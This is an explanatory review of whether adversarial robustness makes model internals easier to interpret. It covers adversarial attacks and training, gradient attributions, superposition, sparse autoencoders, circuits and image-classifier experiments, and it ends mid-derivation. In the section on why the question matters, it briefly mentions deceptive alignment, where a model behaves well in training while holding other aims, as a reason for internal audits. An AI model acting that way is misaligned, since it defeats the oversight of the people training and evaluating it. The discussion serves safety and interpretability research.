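# Does adversarial robustness make language model internals easier to interpret?

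## What robustness, gradients and internals mean here

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output after someone has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. Interpretability is the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers first connected the two in image classifiers, where training a model to resist such alterations tends to give it gradients in which people can recognise the relevant object. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text instead of pixels, and the effect of the same training on them is much less clear. "Easier to interpret" can also mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

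### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the model handles correctly, with the difference chosen to harm the model's performance as much as possible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual illustration, in which the values in a photograph of a panda are shifted by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looks the same to the eye, but the classifier GoogLeNet changes its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

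Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by noting that much of what a classifier does is multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the total moves by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03.

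The perturbation radius, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the alteration, which is measured with a norm. A limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to each value, while a limit in the $\ell_2$ norm caps the straight-line length of the whole change. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation within the radius that maximizes the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

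Adversarial training puts that attack inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum represents the attack and gives the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each example. The expectation averages these losses over the data. The outer minimum is ordinary training, a search for weights that make the average small.

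Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example, takes one step:

$$x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves the pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, whenever a step moves a pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, brings it back within that limit. Engineers then train the model on the altered inputs with the original labels.

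A model trained this way is called a robust model, and the same kind of model after ordinary training is called a standard model. Robustness is always relative to a norm and a radius. Low loss on every allowed perturbation does not guarantee low loss on larger perturbations or on other types of change, such as rotating a picture.

### Gradients and attributions

The derivative in the one-step attack has a second use, as an explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier that scores an image $I$ for class $c$ by a weighted sum, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

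$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This $w$ is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output (or its loss) with respect to each part of the input. Simonyan and colleagues displayed its absolute values as a picture, in which the bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most. A model has perceptually aligned gradients when people can recognise features relevant to the class in such a picture. Attackers and interpreters start from nearly the same vector, which is one reason to expect training against attacks to alter explanations too.

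An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and a gradient is not quite that. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar does far more good in the second. But suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first then supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. Those two amounts are what gradient times input gives. For a model with output $F$, the attribution to input $i$ is

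$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input works perfectly for a weighted sum but can fail badly for other functions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns $x$ zero importance, even though the output is 1 only because $x$ was raised from 0 to 2.

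Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 evenly spaced points usually approximate the integral well enough. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

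Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

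### Tokens and token embeddings

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up each token's vector, called the token embedding, in a table. In GPT-2 Small, the vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens and each embedding has 768 numbers. OpenAI released this 124-million-parameter model in 2019, and researchers still like to use it because it is small enough to analyze in detail. The model's task is to predict the next token, which is the label $y$ in the formulas above.

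Researchers differentiate with respect to a token's embedding because the choice among 50,000 tokens is discrete. This gives 768 derivatives per token. To get one score per token, they can multiply each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and add the products, which is gradient times input again. The result is a row of words highlighted according to their scores, rather than a picture. Embeddings can also be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but the altered vector generally doesn't match any token in the vocabulary. The all-zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as the baseline for text generally doesn't match one either.

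### Features, superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Input gradients and attributions treat the model as one function from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internal activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French or that a bracket is still open. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and measure its strength by how far the activations extend in that direction. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and brackets. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to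 several unrelated things.

Superposition is one explanation for that mess. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and collaborators, developed the idea that networks represent more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which makes the features interfere with one another. If three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, switching one on at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. In a space of many dimensions the directions can be almost at right angles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes, so the false readings are smaller. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition is worthwhile when only a few features are active on any one input, so that most of the possible interference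 never occurs, and the model can tolerate small errors.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to pull overlapping features apart. It approximates a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, and nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used a dictionary of 12,288 features for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, with about 32 active per token. A low reconstruction error at a fixed number of active features means that a few features approximate the activations well, but it doesn't show that the model computes with those features.

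A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. A common test behaviour is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check a proposed circuit of $k$ connections, out of 32,491 in Elimadi's graph of GPT-2 Small, the experimenter leaves those $k$ at their normal values and overwrites all the others with values from a corrupted prompt, one with the names swapped. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

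$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

$Y$ is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. If $Y$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2.8 with only the circuit intact, circuit faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. When a circuit needs fewer connections to reach a given faithfulness, there is less to reverse-engineer.

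### What "easier to interpret" can mean

Someone who calls robust models easier to interpret may mean that the models' gradients are more plausible. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people think the reasons are, and researchers measure it by asking people or by comparing the explanation with words that people have marked. Ancona and colleagues warn that this introduces a bias, because people favour explanations close to their own expectations, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network better.

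A stronger claim is that attributions on robust models are more faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere.

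The common substitute for human judgement is erasure, which means deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes, or keeping only those words to see whether it stays the same. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that large language models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, and that unnatural, cut-up text can itself affect how they behave. All such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists faithfulness as an open validation problem.

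The third possible claim is that robust models have simpler internals, with less superposition, fewer active features and smaller circuits. These properties need not occur together. An SAE might reconstruct a model's activations very well even though the model spreads a behaviour over thousands of connections, so Elimadi measures reconstruction error, active features and circuit size separately. Circuit faithfulness also concerns internals, because it measures how much of a behaviour a set of connections reproduces. It does not show whether highlighted words are the ones the model relied on.

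An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up word weights, starting from −1, and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. Nearly every review in its training data that mentioned a website called CineBlog was favourable, so it learned a weight of +3 for "CineBlog", against +0.2 for "wonderful" and +0.1 for "moving". The review "A wonderful cast and a moving story. Full review on CineBlog" therefore totals 2.3 and is labelled positive. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" and "moving" would satisfy almost any reader, but it is unfaithful. Deleting both words leaves a total of 2.0, which is still positive, while deleting "CineBlog" leaves −0.7 and makes the label negative. A faithful explanation would highlight "CineBlog", but that would look like a bug in the explanation method. A reader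 who trusts the plausible explanation has no warning that the classifier would also label "A dull film. Full review on CineBlog" positive if "dull" had a weight of −0.2.

An explainer can easily be built to make this mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg describe text generators that learn from explanations written by people. These generators learn what people say about reviews, which doesn't guarantee that their explanations reflect how the classifier decides. The opposite error is to reject an explanation because it looks odd. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) describes two hypothetical classifiers that both call a film review positive, one with sensible words highlighted and the other with irrelevant words. Both explanations may be faithful, since the second classifier may have relied on the irrelevant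 words.

### Why the question matters

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes through the model to each weight update, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also need considerably more capacity. Auditing a model's internals also takes researchers a lot of time. Barez and colleagues think such audits may be necessary because behavioural tests can miss failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other aims.

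Robust training would have a second benefit if it also made models easier to audit. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treated this as an unconfirmed hypothesis and thought that confirming it would ease some worries about trusting deep learning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Bereska (2024) based a research proposal on it, arguing that progress in either robustness or interpretability could help the other. The proposal lists as an open question how the relationship carries over to large language models.

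The value of the second benefit depends on which of the claims is true. Faithful attributions or smaller circuits would save an auditor real work. A gain in plausibility alone could leave the auditor worse off, because it could raise their confidence without giving them more information. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

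## What experiments on image models found

The link between robustness and interpretability became well known through pictures of gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained standard and robust image classifiers on the same data and displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients traced edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice. To make these pictures, the researchers only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, whereas earlier work had needed extra techniques to get recognisable images from standard networks.

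The experiments used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect). Separate robust models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, using PGD. The radii below assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
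|---|---|---|---|
| Training radius, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
| Training radius, $\ell_2$ | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| Radius for large alterations, $\ell_2$ | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |

In a second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues started from a test image and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the loss as far as possible within a radius much larger than the one used in training. With a standard model, this produced a grainy version of the original image, while with a robust model it often produced an image that people would take for a member of another class. This is better evidence than a single gradient map, because a map shows only how the loss changes right next to the photograph, while PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, including at images far from the training data.

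The suggested reason was that adversarial training makes a model ignore changes that people also ignore. Tsipras and colleagues called the gradient experiments "only exploratory", and their evidence was images for readers to compare by eye. They also found that robust models trained on the full datasets were less accurate on unaltered images.

### Inverting the last hidden layer

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network, at the activations of the layer just before the output. They call these activations the representation, $R(x)$. If the representation recorded what people consider the main features of an image, two images with nearly the same representation should look alike. To test this, they took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, and altered the source until its representation matched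 the target's as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the altered image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation was almost identical to the target's. With a robust ResNet-50, the altered image resembled the target. This worked from different source images and from random noise, and for target photographs from classes absent from the training data.

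Adversarial training changed the network's behaviour far outside the region that the training attacks covered. The robust networks had trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 3, so small changes to the source image should not move its representation very far. To test whether this alone explained the result, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source image could change and gradually relaxed the limit. The robust network's representation stayed well short of the target's until the limit was much larger than 3.

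Feature visualisation alters an image to maximise a single number in a network's representation. When researchers applied it to a robust network, maximising a given number produced the same recognisable concept, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. The test photographs with the highest values for that number also showed the concept. In a standard network, most of the resulting patterns meant nothing to people. The robust network produced recognisable pictures without the penalty that researchers usually add to discourage unnatural-looking images. That penalty makes it hard to know how much of a picture comes from the network.

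Of the early image experiments, this one is the most relevant to the claim that robust models have simpler internals. A layer in which each number represents one recognisable thing might have less superposition. But Engstrom and colleagues didn't measure superposition, and they judged the visualisations by eye. They also studied only one layer and didn't trace how earlier layers compute it. A very complicated circuit could still produce a tidy final representation. On the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes, the robust network labelled only 57.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

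### Other kinds of robustness, and less of it

Perceptually aligned gradients could be a quirk of adversarial training and have little to do with robustness itself. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, examined this with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

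Smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee that the prediction will not change within some $\ell_2$ distance of the input. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with $\sigma = 0.5$, and altered images along its gradient towards a chosen class. The images took on features of that class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network. With $\sigma = 1$ the resulting images tended to show one coherent object, while with $\sigma = 0.25$ they showed pieces of the object scattered over the picture.

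This supports a general link with robustness, but some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than from anything the network learned. The gradient of a smoothed network is an average of gradients at noisy copies of the image, and Kaur and colleagues used 20 copies for each step. SmoothGrad, a popular method for cleaning up the gradient pictures of standard models, computes the same average.

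Another way to make a network more robust is to penalise large gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this before the work of Tsipras and colleagues, by training on

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the perturbation, so a smaller gradient reduces how much an attacker can change the loss. On digits and letters, networks penalised for large gradients had smoother gradients that made more sense as explanations. Adversarially trained networks had gradients only slightly more interpretable than a standard network's. This seems to conflict with the later results, but Ross and Doshi-Velez used a weaker form of adversarial training, with a one-step attack and unaltered images making up half of the loss.

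The gradients can become readable well before the model is very robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ radii. The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

| Training radius | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
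|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Even the model trained at 1/255 had gradients that matched the object in the image, although an attack at 8/255 defeated it on more than 95% of images. Training at the smallest radii was therefore enough to produce readable gradients on CIFAR-10, and it did not reduce accuracy. But readable gradients are a poor sign that a model will withstand a strong attack.

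### Measuring agreement with people

Very few of these experiments asked anyone other than the researchers to judge the images. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study in which 11 people saw images of digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a chosen target digit. Participants didn't know the original label, and each wrote down the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would most plausibly give. The study compared a standard network, one trained with the gradient penalty, and one trained by distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The images came from MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

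| Participants' judgement | Standard network | Gradient penalty | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target seemed most plausible, MNIST | 2.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Target seemed most plausible, SVHN | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Mistake seemed reasonable, MNIST | 26.0% | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistake seemed reasonable, SVHN | 63.3% | 81.5% | 25.4% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant listed the target digit or found the image unrecognisable. The penalised network did best on every measure, but its differences from the standard network in unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study left out adversarially trained networks, and the participants rated altered images, not gradients.

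Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated heatmaps without collecting new human judgements, using photographs of birds on which people had already drawn a box around the bird. They derived a second box from each network's heatmap of important regions and counted it as correct if the overlap of the two boxes was more than half of their combined area. The standard network succeeded on 60.4% of images and the three robust versions on 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%, with the version given the weakest adversarial training doing best. These results are good evidence about the heatmaps' plausibility but little evidence about their faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful heatmap would score badly if the classifier recognised ducks by the water around them.

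### Whether the gradients mark what matters

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warned in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* against judging heatmaps by their sharpness. Two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce very sharp heatmaps, but other researchers had proved that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, and this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

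Kim and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness on CIFAR-10 with a form of erasure. They ranked the pixels of each image by the gradient, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant value, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked pixels, which should reduce accuracy only slightly. They retrained the network because in ordinary erasure, accuracy may fall just because the network has never seen images with pieces missing. To get the final scores, they subtracted the result for a random ranking.

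Stronger adversarial training generally gave better scores, whether the ranking used the gradient or gradient times input. The one exception was the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks in the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels. Gradient times input scored higher than the plain gradient. This is expected in a test that deletes pixels, because gradient times input estimates each pixel's contribution.

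With the same exception, the networks whose gradients scored as most informative were the least accurate on unaltered images, in a nearly monotonic trade-off. Aggarwal and colleagues saw readable gradients at a radius that did not reduce accuracy, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiments the scores kept rising as the radius grew and accuracy fell. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a gradient can look right to people long before it is as informative as further training could make it.

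Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the test more direct by comparing the two ends of the ranking. They kept only the top $k$% of pixels in every image, trained a new network on those images and measured its accuracy. Then they did the same with the bottom $k$%:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

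A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels ranked as unimportant were more useful than those ranked as important. Robust models had consistently positive scores across four image datasets. Standard models could fail badly, although a simple network trained on SVHN passed.

Both sets of tests score a retrained network, not the one that produced the gradient. A high score therefore shows that the highlighted pixels contain information about the label, but not that the original network used that information.

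To get round this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class, so a network has to use the digit to classify the images accurately. The gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, while those of standard networks highlighted both blocks.

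Shah and colleagues call the second pattern feature leakage. The gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The gradient may be measuring the network's sensitivity accurately, since a standard network might well react if strokes of a digit appeared in the empty-looking block. It would still mislead anyone who read it as a map of the pixels behind this particular prediction. BlockMNIST is the best evidence among these experiments that robust training improves faithfulness as well as appearance, but its images are artificial and very simple.

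### Training for readable gradients directly

If robust training makes gradients readable, training for readable gradients might make a model robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(g(x),\,t(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|g(x)\|_2$$

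Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score and $t(x)$ is a target picture for it. The first added term turns the gradient towards the target, and the second keeps it short. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network, after cleaning with SmoothGrad. The new networks trained only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 |
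|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4 | 2.5 |
| Targets from a robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.4 | 1.8 |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ radius 80/255 | 90.3 | 25.4 |

The four networks with altered gradients were about equally accurate on clean images, so the gap between 14% and 2% must come largely from the content of the targets. An experiment on MNIST supports this. When Noack and colleagues scrambled a growing share of the target's pixels, the networks became less robust, even though their gradients also became shorter, which on its own should have made them more robust.

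The gain in robustness was limited. Adversarial training did better against nearly every attack, often by a wide margin. The new method beat it only on MNIST under the strongest attack, with 11.5% accuracy to 10.9%, and every network there misclassified almost nine images in ten. The design is also somewhat circular, because the targets came from a robust network and might have transferred its robustness in some way unrelated to readability. Noack and colleagues reply that the smoothed targets usually worked better than raw gradients from the same network, so the method does more than transfer that network's robustness. But smoothing could help for reasons other than making the targets look better to people.

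Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust teacher. Their simplest target points from the current image $x$ towards a picture $r$ of the desired class, so that $t = r - x$. Their best target uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. Such a model can estimate how to change a noisy image $x_t$ to make it more probable, either in general or as a picture of class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between those two directions is the one that makes the class itself more probable:

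$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

A ResNet-18 trained with these targets on CIFAR-10 withstood an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 on 55.4% of images, compared with none for the standard network and 60.8% for an adversarially trained one. This is evidence that readable gradients and robustness go together in both directions, and it is much better evidence than the experiment with a robust teacher.

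It isn't clear that readability is the cause, though. Ganz and colleagues got 46.6% with a very crude target, in which $r$ was a single arbitrary training photograph for each class. Few people would try to make a truck look more like a dog by fading in one particular photograph of a dog. The robustness may come from a simpler property that crude targets share with readable gradients, such as broad, smooth patterns. Ganz and colleagues judged the alignment of the finished models' gradients by eye, because they knew of no numerical measure for it.

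### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related. That might be part of why their gradients form recognisable shapes. Language models are transformers, which lack this built-in tendency. Vision transformers apply the same architecture to images by cutting each image into square patches and turning each patch into a vector, much as a language model turns each token into an embedding. Experiments on vision transformers can therefore help separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of working with text.

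Ganz and colleagues also trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_2$ attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Single-photograph targets | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion-model targets | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 72.8 | 43.0 |

The link between aligned gradients and robustness also appeared in a model without convolutions. The transformer trained on diffusion-model targets was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and its gradients looked better aligned. The crude targets helped the transformer far less than they had helped the ResNet, so architecture makes some difference. The images were also small, and adversarial training is known to work poorly on vision transformers trained from scratch.

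If robust language models turn out to have unreadable gradients, the transformer architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The type of input is a more likely reason. Unlike a word, an image patch can change very slightly and still be a valid input, and its gradient is a small picture that people can inspect.

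## Theories of why robust models have readable gradients

Most explanations for the readable gradients of robust image classifiers start from a model simple enough to solve on paper, then check whether real networks behave similarly. They also rely on facts about images, such as the fact that slightly changing every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. These explanations could apply to a language model only if it met some equivalent condition.

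### Features that a small perturbation can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues used an invented classification task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each equal to $0.3y$ plus noise with a variance of 1.

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at $0.3y$ but cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations away from the label's sign, so a classifier that predicts the label from the average's sign is right about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, so ordinary training favours the weak ones.

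An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can turn the mean of each weak feature from $0.3y$ into $-0.3y$, which makes the averaging classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4. Its sign doesn't change, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, the input gradient is simply the list of weights $w$. The worst attack of radius $\epsilon$ lowers the score for the correct label by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With positive weights, the average score for the correct label is

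$$0.9\,w_1+0.3\sum_{i\ge 2} w_i \quad\text{without an attack, and}\quad 0.3\,w_1-0.3\sum_{i\ge 2} w_i \quad\text{with one.}$$

Any weight on a weak feature hurts the classifier under attack, so adversarial training shifts the weight to the strong feature, $x_1$. The gradient, which was spread over 100 noisy features, then points to $x_1$. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, which the robust classifier ignored.

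Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into a general account. They call any function $f$ of the input a feature, and count it as useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero, so that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

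In the example, the attack reduces this quantity from 0.9 to 0.3 for the strong feature and from 0.3 to −0.3 for each weak one, so the weak features are useful but non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many such features, which people cannot see but standard networks rely on.

To test this, they altered each training photograph very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog marked "cat". They trained new networks on it in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The percentages of correct answers were:

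| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would always predict the wrong class. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

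Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image to match its representation in a robust network, which should remove the features that network ignores. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without attacks. Training on images rebuilt from a standard network instead produced almost no robustness.

They also proved a result about gradients directly, for two classes that form Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The gradient of the best linear classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so directions in which the data vary little get a lot of weight. Robust training against $\ell_2$ attacks replaces $\Sigma$ with

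$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

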